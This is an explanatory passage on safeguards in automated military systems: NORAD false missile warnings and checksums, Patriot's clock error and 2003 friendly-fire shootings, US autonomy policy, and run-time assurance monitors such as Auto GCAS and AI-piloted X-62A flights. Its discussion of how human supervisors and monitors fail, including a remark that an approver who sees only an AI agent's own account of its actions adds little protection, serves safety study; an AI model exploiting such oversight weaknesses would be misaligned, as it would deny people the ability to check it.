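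Suppose a message has six digits, three for submarine missiles and three for intercontinental ones, and the checksum is the last digit of their sum. NORAD sends 000 000 with the checksum 0. The chip changes the message to 002 000. SAC's computer adds the digits, gets 2 instead of 0, and reports a communications fault instead of two missiles.

Adding digits is a weak check, though. Five twos make 10, which ends in 0, so the message 222 220 would pass and SAC would see 442 missiles. It is safer to divide the whole message by an agreed number, such as 97, and send the remainder as the checksum:

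| Message received | Last digit of the sum | Remainder after dividing by 97 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 000 (correct) | 0 | 0 |
| 002 000 | 2 | 60 |
| 200 000 | 2 | 83 |
| 222 220 | 0 | 90 |

The remainder shows that all three messages are corrupted. After the June alarms, NORAD added a *cyclic redundancy check*, which applies the same idea to the binary digits of a message.

The sender must calculate the checksum before the message reaches any part that might corrupt it. If the faulty computer had calculated it after inserting the twos, the checksum would have matched the wrong number. A checksum also would not have helped in November 1979, when the system accurately transmitted data about an imaginary attack, because a checksum can only show whether a message changed in transit.

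NORAD also changed the line check by removing the space for a number of missiles from the test message, so a corrupted digit could make the test fail without producing a false attack warning. The old design had the merit of testing the format NORAD would need in a war. But a check that runs all day has many more chances to go wrong than a real attack warning does, so its failures should be recognizable as failures of the check. Security software has since caused a similar problem by crashing the computers it was meant to protect.

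Other changes gave people more information for checking warnings. NORAD installed a display of its outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out. The command posts kept a voice line open between them. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. False warnings continued, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony to Congress four years after the 1981 report.

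### Two kinds of sensor

American officers call their main safeguard "dual phenomenology". They treat a warning as an attack only if two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles both detect the attack. Satellites detect heat and radars detect solid objects, so whatever causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. In 1960, for example, a BMEWS radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as dozens of missiles, but the moon would not have looked like a rocket motor to a satellite. Two satellites of the same design would give much weaker confirmation, because the same error could affect both.

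The rule also requires the two kinds of evidence to reach the officers separately. On 3 June SAC could not check the warning of 2,020 missiles against the BMEWS radars, because the radar data came only through NORAD. But SAC received the satellite data directly, and it showed no launches.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge a missile warning without such a second source. He was on duty at a control centre near Moscow when Soviet satellites reported the launch of a handful of American missiles. Soviet radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, some minutes later. Petrov reported a false alarm before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The radars then detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds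 for rocket exhaust.

Poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union made a mistake more likely. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that Soviet leaders believed the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

Petrov correctly judged the warning false, but he relied on his expectations of how the Americans would attack. The simulated mass attack of November 1979 would have matched those expectations. American officers in June 1980 also reasoned from what an attack ought to look like, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the officers could have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. A second sensor provides better evidence because it does not depend on guessing the enemy's plan.

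Observers disagree about how close the American alarms came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. GAO auditors testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officers might have gone further if the alarms had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. His point is hard to dismiss, since only luck kept the June fault from coinciding with either. Brown worried about the opposite danger, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

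### What waiting costs

A president may not have time to wait for radar to confirm an attack. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Launching American land-based missiles before it lands takes at least five of those minutes, according to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, radars confirm an attack 10 to 15 minutes after the incoming missile is launched. That leaves about 10 to 15 minutes to assess the attack, reach the president and decide.

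A missile from a nearby submarine leaves even less time. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" when the Pentagon telephoned him about the October 1979 radar alarm, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

On another night Odom woke his superior, Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report about 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a colleague who later ran the CIA. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places it in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 fits June better because the faulty chip produced numbers made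 of twos and zeros.

Because time was short, SAC took reversible steps before a warning was confirmed. Starting a bomber's engines early may save the aircraft and does little harm if the warning is false, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. Even reversible steps carry some risk, because the other side may see them and respond with an alert. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger".

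The other way to gain time is to give up the option of launching before the enemy's missiles land. In the autumn of 1979, Odom argued against relying on that option (National Security Archive, 2019). He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that American missiles would mostly hit empty Soviet silos. Planners kept the option anyway because they feared losing their land-based missiles to a first strike.

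The right balance between speed and avoiding false reports depends on what people will do with the warning. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual from the US command responsible for nuclear forces. Under the manual, warnings of an attack on the United States must be "unambiguous", and detection still relies on both infrared and radar. The manual allows more false reports in exchange for speed when the warning is for troops within range of short-range missiles, who lose only a few minutes if they take cover unnecessarily.

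### Automation and the decision to launch

Under American policy, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The command system must always allow their use when the president orders it and never without that specific authorisation (Atlantic Council, 2024). The Soviet Union moved further towards automation in the 1980s with its Perimeter system. If nuclear explosions had occurred and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the whole missile force.

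For weapons in general, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would define it further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous systems. It would also ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike a separate Senate bill, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. That year's defence act was still a bill in December 2026.

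In the alarms of 1979 and 1980, computers supplied false information but people made every decision, so a ban on automated launch decisions would not have prevented any of the alarms. Another part of the Senate draft is more relevant because it would require the Pentagon to record system failures and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false warnings produced by its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year.

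## The Patriot missile system and its human supervisors

Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose computer identifies aircraft and missiles on radar and can fire at them automatically while a crew supervises. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a timing error in its software stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 Americans. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. NORAD's officers had caught their computers' mistakes because they had several minutes to consult separate sensors. The crew that fired at one of the aircraft in 2003 had about a minute and knew little about the target beyond what Patriot's screen showed.

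### How Patriot picks a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station, eight launchers and communications equipment. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how it engaged a Scud:

1. The radar scans the sky and detects an object.
2. The computer checks whether the object behaves like one of the types of target that the operators have told it to intercept.
3. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicts where a Scud would appear next. It then ignores everything outside a small region around that point, called the *range gate*.
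4. If the object turns up inside the range gate, the computer treats it as a Scud. If the Scud is also within reach, Patriot fires, either automatically or on the crew's order.

Patriot can also send a radio query to an object, using a system called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A device on a friendly aircraft should reply with the right code. A missile sends no reply, and neither does a friendly aircraft whose device has failed.

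The crew's screen shows a symbol indicating how the computer has classified the object. The crew can hold fire, but not for long, because a Scud flying at 3,750 miles per hour covers 100 kilometres in a minute.

### The clock error at Dhahran

The Army originally intended to use Patriot in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In Saudi Arabia and Israel the batteries stayed in place, some ran for days, and the Scuds flew more than twice as fast as the targets Patriot was built for.

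Patriot's computer counted the time since it was last switched on in tenths of a second. To predict a missile's position it had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. In binary, one tenth is a recurring fraction, as one third is in decimals. Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer cut the fraction short. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds too short. Over 100 hours this adds up:

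- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the computer was looking for it in the wrong place.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
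| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

GAO gives the percentages for 8 and 20 hours, and the others are scaled in proportion. The distances assume a target moving at 2,000 metres a second, somewhat faster than GAO's figure for a Scud. At a shift of 50% or more, Patriot could not track its target.

On 25 February 1991 the battery protecting Dhahran Air Base had been running for over 100 hours. It could not track the incoming Scud and did not fire. Human supervision was little help against this kind of failure, because the computer made no proposal to fire that the crew could accept or refuse.

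Comparing the time used in the computer's predictions with an independent clock every few hours would have revealed the error. The check had to use the converted time, because the computer's count of tenths of a second was correct. It also had to come before any restart, since restarting set the clock back to zero and removed the error, so a test just after switching on would always have passed. After eight hours the difference was under three hundredths of a second, too small to notice on a wristwatch but easy for another computer to detect.

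Israeli forces found the problem by attaching data recorders to their Patriots. The recordings showed the 20% shift after eight hours. American commanders also had portable recorders but decided not to use them, fearing that they might shut the system down unexpectedly. The worry was reasonable, because NORAD's check of its communication lines had produced false attack warnings. But without the recorders, the Americans had no detailed data on how their batteries were performing.

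The Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack:

- On 11 February the Israeli data arrived. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users were not running Patriot for eight hours at a time.
- On 16 February the office released corrected software.
- On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long.
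- On 25 February the Scud hit the barracks.
- On 26 February the corrected software reached Dhahran.

In the Israeli data, eight hours of operation moved the range gate by 20%. Nobody did the simple calculation that 20 hours would move it by 50%, at which point Patriot would stop working. The check had found the problem, but the people who received the result did not turn it into an instruction that a crew could follow. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds, so an order to restart every eight hours would have protected the batteries until the new software came.

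### Two friendly aircraft

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew fired the missile in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

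The board of inquiry found weaknesses at almost every stage:

- *Classification.* The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq might have. They were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- *The aircraft's IFF.* It had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit.
- *The battery's IFF.* The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
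- *Communications.* Some of the battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and had no wide picture of the airspace.
- *Training.* The Army taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

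The board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

American investigators gave more weight to the aircraft's equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado and that the crew had followed existing procedures. Both points are consistent with the British findings. But some IFF devices will always fail in a large air campaign, so a safe system has to handle those failures.

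The Tornado's IFF also shows the limits of a check before use. Ground crew tested it before the engines started, and it passed. The navigator later confirmed that the switches were in the right position, which showed only that the device was switched on. The board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that a control authority query every aircraft after take-off and get a reply. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the device could fail.

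On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined both shootings. Patriot had mistaken one aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile, so tightening the criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have been enough to prevent both. The board also found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly". Many training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

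These mistakes were more likely because friendly aircraft were far more common than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the war, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board estimated that Patriot, with about 60 batteries in the field, had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If it had two million, two mistaken shootings are an error rate of one in a million. But two of the eleven targets Patriot engaged were friendly aircraft.

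By the same arithmetic, an unanswered IFF query is weak evidence that an object is a missile. If IFF failed on 1% of sorties (an invented figure), 410 friendly flights would not answer, compared with nine missiles, so about 98% of the objects that did not answer would be friendly. Telling missiles from aircraft would then depend almost entirely on recognising how a missile flies.

### Human supervision as a check

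The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. A supervisor who trusts the software adds little protection, and the crew that shot down the Tornado also got almost all their evidence from the system they were supposed to check. Patriot's radar and classification criteria produced the symbol on their screen. The computer had also already used the lack of a reply to the IFF query in classifying the aircraft, so a crew that took the silence as confirmation would have been counting the same evidence twice.

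People find it hard to stay alert when they spend long periods watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, a problem psychologists study as *vigilance*. They also tend to accept a machine's answer in place of their own judgement, which is called *automation bias*, and being told to trust the machine can only make this worse. A person with this bias may act on a false alarm because the machine raised it, or miss a real danger because the machine raised no alarm.

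Patriot crews risked trusting the computer too much, because they might see hundreds of correct classifications before the first wrong one and so have little practice in doubting it. It is hard to say how much this contributed in 2003. The British board named training as one factor among many, and the American board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

More attentive supervisors would help only if they had another source of information besides the system itself. A working data link might have shown the Patriot crew that friendly aircraft were returning along that route. The British board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its IFF broken. A person who approves an AI agent's actions but sees only the agent's own description of them has the same problem. In some fighter aircraft,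 a computer supervises the pilot instead.

### The case for letting the computer fire

Human checks also take time and cause mistakes. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system, because a crew cannot assess dozens of incoming missiles one by one. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

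Whether a human check saves lives depends on how many real missiles there are for each mistaken target. Suppose that a crew's quick review stops half of the mistaken shots, but also wrongly stops 5% of the shots at real missiles. These rates and the heavy attack are invented:

| | Real missiles | Friendly aircraft misidentified | Aircraft saved by the review | Missiles let through by the review |
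|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| A heavy attack | 200 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The review is probably worth having in the conditions of 2003. In the heavy attack, it saves one aircraft but lets ten missiles through, each of which could kill many people. The right amount of supervision therefore depends on the battle. In 2003, Patriot's operators were using a procedure suited to a heavy missile attack, although the sky was full of their own side's aircraft.

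The hardest case is a war with many missiles and many friendly aircraft at once, and the board expected future wars to be more like that. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control over major actions through new software, displays and training.

Each remedy has a different weakness. Crews can practise recognising false alarms, but training gives them no new information during an engagement. A better display could show the speed, height and path behind a classification instead of only a symbol, but it would still rely on the same radar data. Slower modes of fire, in which the crew must give the order or wait for more radar data, might have saved the Tornado. But if the target had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting would have let it get closer to the battery.

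Measures outside the battery avoid some of these drawbacks. The American board proposed safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The British board noted that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered the location and range of the Patriot batteries. Such measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a crew has to judge within a minute.

### Directive 3000.09

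The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on weapons of this kind, in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

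The directive sets several requirements:

- *Testing.* Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot keep an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- *Displays and controls.* Trained operators must be able to understand the system's status and know how to turn functions on and off.
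- *Senior review.* Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.
- *Checks in service.* The armed services must watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for new tests. They must also retest altered software to make sure that important safety features still work.

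The requirement to watch for changes addresses what went wrong at Dhahran. The Army had moved Patriot to a new environment, used it against faster targets and run it far longer than planned. Each change was a reason to test the system again, but the Army did not run an endurance test until after the war.

The directive exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior review if they protect occupied bases from sudden or overwhelming attacks and are meant to engage objects rather than people. It does not mention Patriot, but a battery defending an air base against missiles appears to qualify. The exemption depends on the intended target, and in 2003 the crews intended to hit missiles. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

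The rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" also covers exempt systems, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. A commander could therefore satisfy the rule by deciding when and where to put Patriot into automatic mode. The United States has deliberately kept the phrase flexible. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment varies with the circumstances. The 2003 shootings support that view, since supervision suited to a missile barrage was wrong for a crowded sky. But the flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule.

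On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), aims to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could shorten testing or reduce the scope for human judgement. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the new policy should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Patriot gives that argument some support, because in 2003 the launchers and missiles worked but the classification was wrong.

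The deadline passed in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. By law it must notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain its reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It must also report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

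## Automatic collision avoidance and run-time assurance in fighter aircraft

Run-time assurance is a way to safely use a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a human pilot or a machine-learning program. The controller flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks where it is heading. If the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, the monitor hands control to a verified backup. The US Air Force has used such a system since 2014 to stop F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. This reverses the roles in Patriot, where human crews supervised a computer.

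### A simple guard for a complex controller

Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Engineers can't show that a system meets this standard by test flights alone, since 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 114 years to log a billion hours. They can supplement tests of simple software with exhaustive analysis, but a neural network is often too complex for that, and retraining it produces a new network to analyse.

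The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the *Simplex architecture* to get around this problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented early work towards it at Carnegie Mellon University. In Sha's later version, a system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. According to Crenshaw (2008), whose doctorate Sha supervised, the system keeps the safety of the high-assurance controller and gains the features of the high-performance one.

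Sorting a list shows the idea. A fast but complicated program sorts the list, and a simple program checks the result. If any item is out of order or missing, a slow program that is simple enough to prove correct sorts the original list instead. The check must cover missing items because an empty list would pass a check of order alone. The final list is always correct and is usually produced quickly.

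According to lecture slides by Foo, Sha argued in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* that reliability depends less on diverse components than on a simple, reliable core for the critical functions. This qualifies the usual advice to use diverse components. If two complicated programs disagree, a user cannot tell from the disagreement which one is right.

The standards body ASTM International has turned the approach into a standard for aircraft, F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into five parts:

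- The *complex function* is the controller that nobody has fully verified.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies before the other safety parts use them.
- The *safety monitor* detects when the aircraft is about to leave its safe limits.
- The *recovery function* supplies a safe command and must be ready whenever the monitor selects it.
- The *switch* passes on exactly one command at a time.

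Every part except the complex function must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Like a reference monitor, these parts are easier to verify if they are small. The designers can then improve the complex function with few changes to the aircraft's certification.

ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind, but its worked example also covers piloted aircraft, with the pilot as the complex function. A licence is evidence of skill, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or pass out.

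### When to take over

A monitor that waits for the aircraft to break a limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. They distinguish the *constraint set*, all states in which the vehicle is within its limits, from the *safe set*, the states from which it can stay within them. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the safe set.

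For a vehicle moving straight towards a wall, the calculation is short. Let *v* be its speed and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow it:

1. Braking to a stop takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the vehicle needs *v*²/2*a* of distance.
2. If the sensors, computer and brakes take τ seconds to respond, the vehicle covers another *v*τ before it starts to slow.
3. The monitor must therefore act while the distance to the wall is still at least *v*²/2*a* + *v*τ.

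At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay before braking and brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 180 metres, because the delay distance doubles to 20 metres and the braking distance quadruples to 160 metres.

The time between checks is part of the delay. A monitor that runs ten times a second may react up to a tenth of a second late, which adds 2 metres to the distance travelled at 20 metres per second. The formula also assumes that the vehicle does not speed up during the delay, so the margin must be larger if the controller might be accelerating the vehicle. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

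### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they pass out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

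Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern:

1. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain database, AFRL says, to work out the shape of the ground ahead.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
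4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, it takes control and flies the recovery, as described by Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

The height needed to recover from a dive follows nearly the same rule as the distance to the wall. Gravity cancels about one of the five g in the pull-up, so the aircraft's path curves with a radius of roughly *v*²/4*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 45-degree dive at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), the aircraft loses about 300 metres during the pull-up. If it takes one second to roll upright first, it loses another 140 metres, for a total of about 440 metres. Real terrain and aircraft are too complicated for one formula, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery in flight.

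In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded warning played in the cockpit, and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

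Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by November 2024, the highest published count. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes into the ground. Both organisations helped develop Auto GCAS, and their counts of saves omit needless activations and failures to act. Still, the Arizona case is strong evidence, because the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft was diving at the ground.

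### Keeping needless activations rare

The designers ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Interfering with pilots could defeat the system's purpose, because they can turn it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a pull-up when no collision is coming, would probably make pilots do so.

Suppose one version of an automatic collision avoidance system prevents 99% of crashes when it is on, but interrupts pilots so often that only 70% leave it on. It would prevent about 69% of crashes overall. A version that prevents 95% of crashes when it is on, and stays on in every aircraft, would prevent 95% overall.

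Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that follow from the ranking. To do no harm, Auto GCAS must not activate during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, the system must not activate during landings, and pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying. It must also record data about every activation so engineers can judge whether it was necessary.

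The designers also needed to know when pilots would find a rescue a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run, they rated its timing and their anxiety. Based on the results, the researchers decided not to count a recovery as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still clear the ground.

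In the 45-degree dive above, the aircraft descends about 210 metres in 1.5 seconds. Waiting that long leaves little room for error but gives the system better evidence that it needs to intervene, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. The right compromise depends on how much harm each mistake does. A lift door that reopens unnecessarily delays passengers by only a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing on a person.

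### Changing the command as little as possible

A Simplex switch replaces the controller's command completely. This suits an emergency pull-up, but it might make a robot that works near obstacles all day brake violently and repeatedly, or flip rapidly between controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler method that changes the command only as much as safety requires.

It starts with a number that measures the safety margin. Engineers write it *h*(*x*), where *x* stands for the state of the vehicle, such as its position and speed. The safe set consists of all states in which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For the vehicle approaching a wall, with *d* as the distance left and delays ignored, the margin is the distance it can spare:

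*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

The *control-barrier condition* limits how fast this margin may shrink:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

Here *k* is a positive number the designer chooses. The margin can shrink quickly when it is large but cannot shrink when it is zero, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there.

The next step is to turn the condition into a limit on the controller. Let *u* be the acceleration it commands, with negative values for braking:

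1. The distance falls at the rate *v* and the speed changes at the rate *u*, so *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *vu*/*a*.
2. The condition becomes −*v* − *vu*/*a* ≥ −*kh*.
3. For a moving vehicle, this means that *u* ≤ −*a* + *akh*/*v*.

The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the controller's command by minimising the square of the difference between them. In this example, it passes through any command below the limit and replaces any other with the limit. For an aircraft or robot with several controls, a computer must solve a small optimisation problem, a *quadratic program*, at each step.

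The table shows four moments at which the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the controller requests an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The brakes can again slow the car at up to 5 metres per second squared, and *k* is 0.5 per second.

| Distance to wall (m) | Margin *h* (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command after Simplex switch | Command after barrier filter |
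|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | +2.5 | +2 | +2 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The switch does nothing until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently, though a larger *k* would make it behave more like the switch. Even when the margin is zero, the filter calls for no more braking than the car can deliver. This is essential because a command the brakes cannot carry out would give no protection.

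When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a problem of this kind, the filter was slightly more cautious than the switch. The main difficulty is finding a suitable *h*. For a car and a wall, *h* can be written in one line, but for a manoeuvring aircraft it may be impractical to calculate. Engineers then have the system simulate the recovery, as Auto GCAS does.

### AI pilots on the X-62A

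The same approach lets engineers test AI in flight before anyone can show that the AI is safe by itself. The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. In 2023 it took part in the first dogfight between a human pilot and an AI in real aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). The flights were part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Copp (2024) reports in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour.

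Human safety pilots stay aboard the X-62A and can disengage the AI. MiGFlug's *AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, from a company that sells jet flights, says the pilots have never had to do so in more than 60 flights. It also says the AI flew nose to nose with a human-piloted F-16, as close as 2,000 feet and at speeds up to 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart, too close for a safety pilot to be the only protection. Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy* also cites 30 years of safety protections built into the aircraft.

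Sixty flights without a disengagement are encouraging but provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if every flight had the same chance of a problem, a system that averaged one problem per 100 flights could easily complete 60 without one. The engineers also change the software between tests, so early flights are weaker evidence about the current version.

In April 2026 the test school tried out enhanced safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking operating limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler gives no figures on how often the rules intervened. In other tests that month, AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026).

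The Air Force is also testing AI on ordinary F-16s fitted with a conversion kit. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights in which a pilot could use a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit lets engineers add an experimental controller without changing the jet's core software.

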